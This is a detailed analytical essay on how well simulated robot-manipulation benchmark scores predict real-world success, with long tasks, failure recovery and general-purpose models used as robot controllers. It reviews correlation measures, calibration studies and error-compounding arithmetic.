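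Epoch's writer suggests instead that people pick tasks they do at work, try AI on them at regular intervals, and forecast when the results will be good enough to use. The writer gives at least even odds that AI will manage each of three such tasks by early 2029, but doesn't expect to lose their job by then. Once AI can do one part of a job, another part becomes the bottleneck, so forecasts that reduce a job to a single skill tend to be too early.

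Brooks argues from history in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes longer, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50. He first saw a talk about a self-driving car in 1987 and rode in one in 2012. The robotaxi company Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. When a reader asked whether AI might shorten these intervals, Brooks answered that people always believe their own time is different. His warning is fair, but his examples can't show that the intervals are fixed.

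The best reply to this argument is that more skilled robots would require less change from an organization. Deployment is slow and expensive partly because engineers have to prepare the robot for each site. At a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, staff from the robot company Galbot had to train its robot on every new item. Companies build humanoids because a machine that could fit into an existing job would remove much of this preparation. If skills begin to transfer easily to new places, some barriers that now look organizational will shrink. Liability, repairs and safety approval would remain.

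If organizations determine how fast robots spread, adoption will be gradual between 2027 and 2030 whatever happens to the scores, and its speed will vary widely by industry. If a jump in robots' skill led to mass adoption in many unrelated industries within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against this view. Slow adoption alone wouldn't prove it right, because people who expect robots to remain clumsy also predict slow adoption. A better test is whether employers are slow to buy robots that already do a job well and cheaply in trials. If they are, something other than lack of skill is slowing adoption.

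### Six questions that separate the views

Goldberg's argument implies that simulated and real scores will agree least on tasks that depend on delicate contact. The builders of proxy simulations expect the scores to agree for policies that learned from real data.

Understanding AI reports that the newest model from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, can remember at most 15 minutes of its own actions, which could make long tasks difficult. Gervet isn't worried. He thinks robot companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes, and expects developers of general-purpose AI to supply the long-range planning. The newsletter's writer doubts that the work divides so neatly, because people often change their plans when a step doesn't go as expected. If Gervet is right, better general AI models will quickly make robots better at long tasks too.

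Forecasters of robot progress disagree about what it will take for skills to transfer to new objects and places. Pete Florence, the chief executive of Generalist AI, told the newsletter that a change of background is basically "solved" for his company's robots. He said a harder case is a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles. Optimists expect more data to solve such cases, while Hurst and LeCun think robots need a different approach.

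In *GEN-1*, Generalist AI claims success rates above 99% on several simple tasks. A robot that repeated such a task 100 times an hour at 99% would still fail about eight times in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable in paid work if someone is there to help. Sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, drop a package a few times an hour and rely on human operators when they do, yet they have sorted more than 100 million packages. Fung suggests measuring how long a robot can work before someone has to step in. That period could be short in a staffed warehouse, but it would have to be much longer in the home of someone who can't pick up what the robot drops.

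AI agents that do office tasks using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard can help show whether physics explains the gap between robots' benchmark scores and their real-world performance, because friction and touch don't affect these agents. If they also do much worse at real work than on their benchmarks, the difficulty of simulating contact can't be the whole reason that robots lag, and the argument that benchmarks leave out the messy parts of jobs becomes stronger. If their scores carry over well to real work, physics becomes a more likely explanation for the robots' gap.

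If the lag is stable, a forecaster can take the date of a simulated score and add a fixed number of years. If it is shrinking, as the optimists believe, that method will give dates that are too late. The sceptics' argument suggests that the lag is short for picking up rigid boxes and much longer for work that depends on touch, so using the lag for boxes to forecast kitchen work would give dates that are too early. If organizations set the pace, the delay before regular use will differ so much between industries that each one needs its own estimate.

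## Whether a simulated score predicts the real one

For short tasks such as picking up a can, a simulated score predicts the real one fairly well if the policy was trained on real robot data. Simulated scores usually rank such policies correctly and differ from the real scores by 4 to 14 points. The scores agree less on tasks that need precise contact, such as inserting a tube. Policies trained in simulation also tend to score higher there than on a physical robot.

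### How researchers compare the two scores

In a *paired test*, researchers run the same policies on the same tasks both on a physical robot and in simulation. The strictest tests also copy every starting arrangement from the real table into the simulator. Each policy gets a real score *R* and a simulated score *S*, and researchers calculate how well the two sets of scores agree.

With bars marking averages over all the policies, the formula for the Pearson correlation, *r*, is

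*r* = Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² × Σ(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)²]

The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. If no two policies tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² / [*N*(*N*² − 1)]

where *N* is the number of policies and *dᵢ* is the difference between policy *i*'s real rank and its simulated rank. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

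Spearman's measure treats all swaps of neighbouring policies as equally bad. Swapping two policies whose real scores differ by two points may be bad luck, however, while swapping two that differ by 40 points means that the simulator is wrong. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

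MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *V*(*i*, *j*)

Here *V*(*i*, *j*) is the real gap |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| if the simulator ranks policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Two invented simulators show the difference.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 3 | Simulator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| L | 66% | 65% | 40% |
| M | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| N | 10% | 15% | 15% |

Each simulator ranks one pair of policies in the wrong order. Simulator 3 puts L ahead of K, and Simulator 4 puts M ahead of L. In both cases two policies are one rank out, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. But K and L differ by only 4 points in reality, so Simulator 3's MMRV is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2 points. L and M differ by 36 points, so Simulator 4's MMRV is 18 points. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 for Simulator 3 and 0.79 for Simulator 4.

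Pearson's *r* depends heavily on which policies the researchers include. Almost any simulator will produce a high *r* if the policies range from useless to excellent. If the policies are all about equally good, small random differences can produce a low *r*. None of the three measures detects a level error, so a forecaster also needs the average gap between simulated and real scores.

### Agreement on picking, placing and folding

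SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests by Li and colleagues, copies two robot set-ups that many laboratories use. Every policy they tested had learned from real recordings. On one set-up, they compared six versions of robot policies on three kinds of task: picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. The correlations between simulated and real scores were 0.98, 0.86 and 0.94, averaging 0.924, and the average MMRV was 5.6 points.

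The average correlation probably overstates how well the simulator predicts real scores. Three of the six versions were the same policy, RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, after 15% of it and at the end. A barely trained policy fails everywhere, which widens the range of scores and raises the correlation. The low MMRV is more convincing, because it means that the policies the simulator ranked in the wrong order were mostly about equally good. The simulator was less accurate at predicting success rates. In a separate check with three policies on the drawer tasks, simulated success rates differed from real ones by about 14 percentage points on average, even in the most realistic version of the simulation. Li and colleagues aimed only to help developers identify the better policy, not to match real success rates.

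Li and colleagues also tested a way to rank policies without a simulator. Developers often check how closely a policy's predicted movements match recorded movements that were not in its training data. This prediction error had a correlation of only 0.31 with real performance, a third of the simulator's correlation. That is another reason for caution about Generalist AI's scaling curves, which track the same kind of error, although it may predict real performance better within one company's family of models than across the mixed group that Li and colleagues tested.

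*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison from the Allen Institute for AI, tested robot policies on picking up objects in simulated houses that none of the policies had seen. It compared the results with 752 real picking attempts from RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test the same policies on physical robots. The simulated and real results had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The policies were mainly Physical Intelligence's π models, which were trained mostly on real data.

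The real and simulated tests used different scenes and different scoring. Real attempts could earn partial credit, while a simulated attempt had to lift the object at least a centimetre. These differences make the correlation more impressive, but it can't show how far apart the real and simulated scores are. Kim and colleagues also found positive correlations for opening and closing drawers and doors, but with fewer real attempts and much more uncertainty.

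In one of their side experiments, Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 beat its predecessor π0 by 14 points at picking with some wordings of the instruction. With wording that was common in the robots' training data, the two scored within one point of each other. Even a simulator with perfect physics would therefore mislead a forecaster if its instructions were unlike those that people give to real robots.

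Other studies compare tasks instead of policies. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, trained π0.5 separately for each task on real data, then scored it on a physical robot and in simulation from matching starting arrangements. They tested 22 combinations of robot and task, usually with 30 to 100 attempts in each setting. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.97. The simulated score, which averages the stages of a task that the robot completes, differed from the real one by about 4 points on average and never by more than 11. It was too high about as often as too low.

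The 0.97 means that tasks that were hard for the real robot were also hard for the simulated one. It doesn't show that the simulator could identify the better of two policies, because the test covered only one model. This kind of test is more useful, though, for forecasting how well a particular robot will do a new task, and an average error of 4 points is small. With 50 attempts each in simulation and the real world, and a true success rate of 70% in both, chance alone would make the measured rates differ by about 7 points on average. Averaging over stages and matching the arrangements reduce that noise, so the result is about as good as a test of this size could produce.

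X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. Before the test, engineers adjusted the simulated arms until the same commands brought them to within millimetres of the physical arms' positions.

### How training data affects the direction of the error

All of these policies had learned mainly from the real world. GSWorld, a simulator built from photographs of real scenes and objects, allows a comparison with policies that learned in simulation. In *GSWorld*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) first trained two policies, ACT (a relatively small network) and π0, on real data alone. The table gives the policies' scores on four tabletop tasks, with half credit for completing an intermediate step.

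| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a bottle on a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce on bread | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack two cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans on and beside a rack | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 40.5% | 55% | 43.5% |

(The paper prints 41% for ACT's simulated average, but its four scores average 40.5%.)

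The simulator understated ACT's real score by 9.5 points and π0's by 11.5. It still scored π0 higher overall and ranked the two correctly on all three tasks where their real scores differed. The evidence for the ranking is weak, because each real score comes from ten trials and one more success would raise it by ten points. The evidence that the simulator understates scores is stronger, because all eight simulated scores were below the real ones. That would happen about once in 256 times if each simulated score were equally likely to be above or below the real one.

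Jiang and colleagues then trained policies entirely in the simulator. After each round, they collected new demonstrations that began shortly before the point where an attempt had failed, and trained again. Over five rounds, the average score rose from 35% to 75% in simulation and from 30% to 63.75% in the real world. This time the simulator overstated real ability in every round, by 5 points at first and by 11 at the end. The ratio was steadier than the gap, with the real score between 84% and 87% of the simulated one in each round.

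The same simulator therefore underestimated the real-world success of policies trained on real data and overestimated that of policies trained in simulation. Policies probably succeed slightly less often when images and motor responses differ from those in their training data. Hickok's five simulation-trained policies fit this pattern, since they too scored higher in simulation than on a physical robot.

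The best-known scores, from LIBERO and BEHAVIOR, come from closed simulations, so they probably overstate what the same policies would do on a physical robot with the same objects, though by how much is unclear. X Square Robot points out in its report that several broad benchmarks, including BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboTwin 2.0, do not tie their scores to real performance. Jiang and colleagues' ratio of about 0.86 comes from four short tabletop tasks, so it is not a sound estimate for household chores that take ten minutes.

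### Disagreement on RoboDojo

RoboDojo, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has separate leaderboards for simulation and physical robots. In *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared nine models that appear on both. The Spearman correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.58. They also used a neural network to estimate from video how far each attempt got, and the correlation for this progress measure was only 0.18. Liu and colleagues concluded that simulated performance "cannot represent real-world performance".

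Much of the disagreement in success rates could be chance. Eight of the nine models succeeded in fewer than 5% of their real attempts. The percentages imply that the second-place model succeeded 8 times in 170 attempts, and the two tied for sixth succeeded 3 times each. A few more successes or failures would change that order. The exception, π0.5, ranked first among the nine on both leaderboards, with 17.1% on physical robots and 8.7% in simulation. The Pearson correlation between the published success rates is 0.71 with π0.5 and 0.19 without it, so most of the agreement comes from that one model.

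The progress measure is less vulnerable to this problem, because a failed attempt still earns a score. But the two leaderboards share only six tasks, so a model could rank high on one and low on the other even if the simulator is accurate. The videos also came from RoboDojo. Liu and colleagues do not report whether a model's two entries were trained on the same data. If the simulated entries were trained on simulated demonstrations, they had the same advantage as Jiang and colleagues' simulation-trained policies.

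The six shared tasks provide the most useful evidence. Across them, every model made less progress on physical robots than in simulation, but the drop varied greatly by task. Filling a pen holder went slightly better on physical robots, and some models lost only a little at stacking bowls or sweeping blocks. The biggest losses were in inserting tubes, hanging mugs and classifying objects, which Liu and colleagues attribute to precise alignment and complex contact. That explanation fits tubes and mugs better than classifying objects, which depends at least partly on recognizing the objects.

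RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard gave no sign of this. Of its four task categories, models got furthest on precision tasks, so a forecaster who read only the simulated results would have expected precise work to reach factories first.

The next table sets out the studies by where the policies had learned.

| Study | Compared | Training data | Agreement | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 policy versions | Real | *r* = 0.92 | About 14 points off on drawers |
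| Kim and colleagues | Policies at picking | Mostly real | *r* = 0.96, ρ = 0.98 | Different scoring |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues | 1 model, 22 robot–task pairs | Real | *r* = 0.97 | 4 points off, in both directions |
| *X2Real Technical Report* | 1 model | Real | *r* = 0.84 | Not given |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 policies, 4 tasks | Real | Same order | 10 to 12 points too low |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5 rounds of training, 4 tasks | Simulated | Rose together | 5 to 11 points too high |
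| Hickok | 5 policies | Simulated | Same order | 9 to 31 points too high |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 models | Not reported | ρ = 0.18 to 0.58 | Too high on the shared tasks |

Training data explains quite well whether simulated scores are too high or too low. It doesn't explain the poor ranking on RoboDojo, because Hickok's simulator ranked simulation-trained policies correctly. Chance and the different sets of tasks explain some of the poor ranking, and the rest probably comes from physics.

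### Why picking transfers and precise contact does not

Engineers can largely correct a simulator's unrealistic images and motors, but not its errors in contact.

Inaccurate images can badly distort a simulated score. Octo-Base, one of the policies that Li and colleagues tested, never picked up the Coke can when the simulated arm had its default colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. To check that the policy was also sensitive to the arm's appearance in the real world, the team wrapped a physical robot's arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than a rival policy's. The team reduced the error by pasting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated scene and copying real textures onto the objects and the arm. On the drawer tasks, this cut the average gap between simulated and real success from 27 points to 14. Correcting the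 background and the drawer but not the arm made the ranking worse than correcting nothing, perhaps because the policies handle mismatched images worse than consistently artificial ones.

Errors in how simulated motors move can also be corrected. When Li and colleagues gave the simulated arm the same control settings as the physical one and replayed a recorded grasp, the hand missed the can. They then searched for settings that made the simulated arm follow recorded movements, and the replay succeeded. Small errors remain even after careful calibration. Yang, Huang and colleagues calibrated a two-armed robot and replayed a recording they had not used for calibration. The first joint of the right arm was typically off by 0.019 radians, which would move a hand 60 centimetres from the joint by about 11 millimetres.

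An error of that size rarely matters in picking. The gripper opens wider than the object, and its closing fingers push the object towards the middle. A policy that watches its cameras can also correct its aim as the hand approaches, and it can try again. In Kim and colleagues' simulated picking test, π0.5 closed or opened its gripper on an object between two and three times on average before it succeeded. If the simulator gets one grasp wrong, the whole attempt may still end as it would on a real robot.

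Friction matters little for a similar reason. Two fingers that each press with force *F* can hold an object of weight *W* if 2μ*F* ≥ *W*, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If a gripper presses with 20 newtons per finger on a can weighing 3 newtons, a coefficient of 0.075 is enough to hold it. Rubber on metal is well above that, so a simulator that uses 0.3 when the true value is 0.6 still predicts a successful lift. When Li and colleagues varied the mass of the can and the friction of the fingers, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. It also did so with a different physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates motion and contact.

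Inserting a tube allows much less error. If the hole is a millimetre wider than the tube, an 11-millimetre aiming error causes failure unless the policy corrects nearly all of it. Once the tube touches the rim, whether it slides in or tilts and jams depends on friction and the angle between tube and rim. Near the boundary between these outcomes, a small error in the simulated friction turns a success into a failure, or the reverse. A simulator with the same friction error in both tasks can still predict the result for the can correctly.

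Contact is also harder to correct than images or motors, because physics engines don't calculate it exactly. Many treat touching surfaces as if joined by stiff springs, and engineers choose the stiffness that makes the result look right. Settings chosen for one engine may not work in another. Yang, Huang and colleagues used recordings of a real robot to fit the contact settings for a sponge, a shuttlecock and a pen in one engine, then copied them to a second. There, the robot could no longer lift the sponge, and the shuttlecock and the pen rolled away before the hand closed. The team got the robot to complete all three tasks by changing how stiff the contact was and how quickly rolling objects slowed down, but neither change corrected a measurement of the sponge or the pen.

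Yang, Huang and colleagues' simulated scores for folding cloth and clothes differed from the real ones by 3 to 8 points, about the same as for rigid objects. Goldberg's argument might suggest a larger gap for soft objects, but a fold can be a centimetre off and still count. The error a task tolerates seems to predict the sim-to-real gap better than the material does. If so, simulated scores are a reasonable guide to when robots will be able to pack boxes and sort laundry, but a poor guide to when they will be able to fit connectors.

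### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Developers don't have to choose between thousands of cheap simulated trials that may be wrong and a few accurate real ones. Statisticians have a technique for combining them, called prediction-powered inference, and a method called SureSim applies it to robots. Researchers run a policy in simulation from a large number *N* of starting arrangements. They pick *n* of these at random and run them on the physical robot too. The estimate of the real success rate is

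average of all *N* simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the *n* pairs

Because the paired trials measure the simulator's error directly, the estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 5,000 simulated attempts. In 100 paired attempts, it succeeds 70 times in simulation and 60 times in reality, so the corrected estimate is 72% − 10% = 62%. The precision of this estimate depends on how often the paired results disagree. If 11 attempts succeed only in simulation and 1 succeeds only in reality, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the 100 real attempts alone. Researchers would need roughly 210 real attempts to get the same precision without the simulator.

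The simulator can also make the estimate worse. Suppose that 23 attempts succeed only in simulation and 13 only in reality. The totals are still 70 and 60, but the standard error is now 5.9 points, so the researchers would have done better to ignore the simulator. The solution is to give the simulated data less weight when it predicts individual attempts badly:

average of the *n* real results + λ × (average of all *N* simulated results − average of the *n* simulated results in the pairs)

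Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 uses only the real trials. With the best λ and a very large *N*, the squared standard error is 1 − *c*² times what the real trials alone would give, where *c* is the correlation between real and simulated results on individual attempts. In the first example, *c* is 0.76, which reduces the number of real trials needed by more than half. In the second, *c* is 0.22, which reduces it by about 5%.

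A high correlation between policies' average scores, like SIMPLER's 0.92, does not guarantee a high *c*. The two invented simulators have identical level errors, and either could rank policies perfectly. So a developer has to measure *c* with real trials before counting on any savings.

A correction measured on one policy also doesn't reliably work for others. Jiang and colleagues' simulator understated π0's real score by 11.5 points. Adding that amount to ACT's simulated 40.5% gives 52%, close to its real 50%. Adding it to the simulation-trained policies' simulated 75% gives 86.5%, but their real score was 63.75%. Forecasters therefore need real trials of each new generation of policies, especially if developers change what they train on.

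This is practical for short tasks, since 100 trials take less than two hours at the pace of Chen and colleagues' physical station. But the correction covers only the situations in the paired trials, so 100 attempts at one table provide no evidence about performance in other people's kitchens. For a household chore with a ten-minute limit, 100 attempts could take nearly 17 hours of robot time, not counting the work of resetting the kitchen.

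## Long tasks and planning

Most tests that compare simulated with real scores use short tasks, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer. A household chore requires many such steps in a row, so a robot that does each step well can still fail at most chores. Short benchmarks therefore overstate how well robots can do chores, even when the simulated scores match the real ones exactly.

### How small failures add up

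If a task has *n* steps and a robot completes each one with probability *p*, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

If the robot notices and repairs 80% of its slips, its success rate at each step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and its success rate for the whole task rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, all with 95% success on the first try at each step.

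| Slips repaired | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | 88% | 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% | 88% |

Without repairs, the robot completes half of tasks about 14 steps long. If it repairs 80% of its slips, it completes half of tasks 69 steps long, although its first attempts are no better. Better recovery can therefore greatly lengthen a robot's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

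The formula assumes that the steps are independent. Sometimes failures are concentrated in certain kitchens instead, and the robot completes more tasks than the formula predicts. For example, a robot that succeeds at every step in half of all kitchens and at 90% of steps in the rest still averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%.

Dependence between steps can also make a long task harder to finish. For example, a robot may take a bottle from a shelf with a grip that makes pouring impossible. He and colleagues cite a study of BEHAVIOR tasks in which finishing one skill did not always leave the robot ready to begin the next. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* shows why training data doesn't easily fix this. In BEHAVIOR's 20,000 demonstrations, people put a drill into a toolbox 30 times, but the two preceding actions came in 16 combinations,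 each with one to five examples. So a policy trains on few examples of starting a step from most of the states that earlier steps leave. A benchmark that tests each step from a tidy starting state will therefore overstate *p*.

The calculation also assumes that the robot can undo most of its mistakes. In cooking it often can't, for example when it burns food. In one of AutoLab and Anyverse's simulated runs, chopped food scattered into the sink and stayed there until the attempt ended. If a robot could repair only 40% of its slips while cooking, it would complete 54% of 20-step recipes instead of 82%. Repairs also take time. In another run, the robot dropped an ear of corn and picked it up, but ran out of time before it finished sorting the vegetables.

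### Choosing the steps

"Planning" covers deciding which steps to take, keeping track of which are done, and changing course when a movement fails. Current systems are much better at deciding on steps than at checking their progress or recovering from failed movements.

The best evidence comes from general-purpose AI models. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated arms in all 42 RoboDojo tasks without any specialized policy. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of the arms, and replied with a target position for one or both hands. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements. The model succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 specialized policies on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up.

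Unlike the policies, GPT-6 Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which may explain part of its three-point lead. The results for each kind of task are more informative. The table uses RoboDojo's five groups, with task counts from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026).

| Group | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialized policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 8 | 31.0% | 4.4% |
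| Generalization | 12 | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 6 | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8 | 8.3% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 8 | 4.0% | 20.4% |

GPT-6 Astra arranged numbers to make the largest possible value in 60% of attempts, while every specialized policy succeeded less than 5% of the time. But it failed all 50 attempts at tic-tac-toe, which one specialized policy completed 59% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is very unlikely to have failed because it couldn't work out a move. It also failed every attempt at a mahjong task that another policy completed 90% of the time, even though Zhang and colleagues show it picking out the correct tile.

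*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across 164 simulated tasks from five benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depend on understanding the instruction, 36% at tasks that need precision and 33% at long tasks. More of the long tasks come from harder benchmarks, which exaggerates the difference. Within a single benchmark, the model did 13 to 29 percentage points worse on long tasks than on tasks that test understanding.

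Some of the failures at long tasks were planning mistakes. When instructed to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside, the model opened the drawer, which then blocked the arm's path to the bowl. The steps were sensible, but the plan did not account for this obstruction.

AutoLab and Anyverse tested whether prompting a policy with each step of a chore improves its performance. One version of the policy received only the full instruction, while the other also received a prompt naming the current step, chosen by a separate AI model. On 12 BEHAVIOR tasks, the version with step-by-step prompts succeeded in 31% of 120 attempts and the version without them in 46%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the version without prompts averaged 40% over three rounds of testing, but the prompts clearly didn't help. Success was no higher, at 25% to 28%, when the team used information from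 the simulator to check when each step was finished and the next could begin.

### Keeping track of progress

The same view can call for different actions at different stages of a chore. For example, a closed fridge may look the same before and after a robot puts the food away. To address this, He and colleagues gave their policy access to images from the previous two seconds and trained a separate network to estimate the task's progress. The network divided each chore into 5 to 15 stages. The team did not measure how much this contributed to its second-place finish.

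AutoLab and Anyverse found that lengthening a policy's visual history from two frames to six raised its success rate from 47% to 54% on their 12 real tabletop tasks. But six frames cover less than nine seconds, so they can help a robot see that an object is slipping but not remember what it did five minutes ago.

General-purpose models remember more. Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra covering coloured blocks with cups and later returning to the right ones. Judging whether a step has worked is harder for them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the report on SenseNova's system, found that the model often struggled to verify success or identify which condition of a task it had not yet met. In a test designed to resemble real use, it could lose track of side effects, such as leaving a fridge open. In another evaluation, it declared a task complete while an egg that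 should have been upright lay on its side.

Some of the difficulty of long tasks is unrelated to handling objects. Of the 12 benchmarks in the SenseNova study, GPT-6 Astra had its lowest success rates on BEHAVIOR and on LHPR-VLN, in which a robot follows long instructions for moving through buildings. LHPR-VLN involves no handling of objects, so poor grasping can't explain the low score.

### Recovering from a failed movement

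The most detailed study of recovery is AutoLab and Anyverse's November 2026 paper on A²-MEAS, in which a fast policy controls the robot and a slower reasoning model intervenes when something goes wrong. For example, the robot might be placing a coffee filter on a cup when one edge of the filter's ring slips below the rim.

1. The system pauses the robot and saves what the cameras saw and which movements the robot made.
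2. Other programs locate the ring and the cup and check whether the robot can safely lift the ring.
3. The reasoning model writes a correction, such as lifting the ring, moving it over the opening and lowering it again.
4. An *adapter*, a small network attached to the policy, uses the correction, the images, the recent history and the movement the policy was about to make to produce a different movement.
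5. The robot carries out part of that movement and the system checks the result. It allows three retries and 60 seconds for each failure.

The adapter is needed because an instruction to "try again" doesn't specify how the next attempt should differ. To train the adapter without changing the policy, the team compared the policy's proposed movements with what human operators had done from the same positions, and had the reasoning model describe the differences in words.

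Supervision and correction together account for the rise from 40.6% to 45.4% on BEHAVIOR's public arrangements. On the held-out arrangements, where the smaller supervising model sometimes interrupted the robot needlessly, they added only 1.1 points, which could be chance. A more controlled test ran the same policy on 12 tasks with and without the adapter. The adapter raised success from 42% to 53%, and from 51% to 58% on a fresh set of arrangements. Each figure comes from 120 attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but success rose on both sets.

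The system was still far from repairing 80% of its failures. In the roughly 70 attempts where the adapter version detected a failure, the robot fixed the immediate problem in 55% and finished the chore in 44%. A comparison version, which only restated the correction as an instruction to the unchanged policy, finished the chore in 39% of the attempts where it detected a failure. The learned correction seems to have helped a little, but most of the rescued chores didn't depend on it.

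Learned recovery worked much better than retrying on a real coffee-making robot, which takes about four minutes to make a cup. The tests covered two steps, placing a filter on the cup and removing it afterwards. Each trial began after the robot had missed its grip and moved back. When the unchanged policy tried again, it completed the placing step in 14 of 100 trials and the removing step in 8. With an adapter that used the history of the failure, it completed them in 94 and 82.

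The low scores for simple retries show that the assumption of independent attempts can be badly wrong. A robot that has just missed is very likely to miss again, presumably because it sees almost the same scene and makes almost the same movement. If a robot succeeded at 95% of steps and repaired 14% of its slips, it would complete 42% of 20-step tasks. If it repaired 94% of its slips, it would complete 94% of those tasks. But the adapter had trained on corrections, and both tests began with one familiar kind of mistake. The tests show that a robot can learn to recover from a failure its developers expect, which is useful in a coffee kiosk, but a home would produce many failures that nobody had prepared for.

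General-purpose models can recover without such training if they have enough time. The SenseNova team also ran GPT-6 Astra, with its notes from demonstrations, on RoboDojo. When they allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, its success rate roughly tripled to 81.9%. It completed about three-quarters of the attempts it had not finished within the normal limit, and its success rate rose most on precision tasks.

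The SenseNova team also tried the model on eight physical robot set-ups and found that safety, wear on the machine and the need to work at a reasonable speed ruled out long strings of retries. A simulated robot can knock a charger against a socket 30 times without damaging either. Any simulated score that depends on extra steps will therefore overstate real performance by more than an ordinary score does.

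### Physical control is now the tighter limit

GPT-6 Astra already succeeds almost every time at tasks that make few physical demands. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot company Galbot tested it on ten simulated RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up objects and putting them in the right place. The model succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 for π0.5.

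In Galbot's tests on ten harder RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra did better overall when it worked with a skilled controller, π0.5. GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 26% of attempts. When π0.5 proposed the movements and GPT-6 Astra approved or corrected them, success rose to 48%, and 86% of the robot's movements came from π0.5. On the same mix of tasks, π0.5 alone has a published success rate of about 16%, although Galbot had chosen mostly tasks on which π0.5 does badly. Adding π0.5 helped most with physical work. With partial credit, the score for building a tower rose from 12 to 64, and the score for folding clothes rose from 40 to 100. GPT-6 Astra did better alone at sorting objects into categories.

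*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the physical demands more deliberately. It set up 16 household tasks on a physical robot and in a matching simulation, and gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each task in each setting.

| What the robot must do | Example | Tasks | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip in the right place and line objects up | Hang a hat | 5 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
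| Also control how hard it pushes or pulls | Pull the cap off a marker | 7 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also let go and grip again partway through | Unscrew a bottle cap | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The tasks also differ in how much the robot has to see and judge, so force may not explain the whole decline. But unscrewing a bottle cap takes almost no planning, and the model sometimes turned a cap without getting it off. The simulated and real results agree well for contact tasks, perhaps because the team adjusted the simulation to match measured contact, but with only three attempts per task, the test couldn't have detected a moderate gap.

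Better sensors could relax this limit. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on five simulated tasks that depend on contact. It succeeded in 14% of attempts with cameras alone, and in 50% when it also received the forces on the gripper as text. This supports Brooks's claim that dexterity needs touch, and suggests that a general-purpose model can make some use of touch without special training.

Results on physical robots are less favorable. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40% of Zhou and colleagues' real trials and failed some tasks completely. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real trials because the model kept giving unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success, but those trials were a selected sample and can't be used to estimate the model's real success rate.

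Specialized policies also have trouble with real tasks of only a few steps. AutoLab and Anyverse trained their policy separately for each of 12 real tabletop tasks, such as cutting a cucumber, putting away a USB drive and packing a parcel. With the supervising model switched off, it succeeded in 57.9% of 240 attempts, and π0.5 in 26.7%. The same kind of policy scored 94% on the simulated RoboTwin suite. The simulated score was 36 points higher than the real one for their policy and 53 points higher for π0.5, but these differences do not measure the sim-to-real gap because the simulated and real tasks were different.

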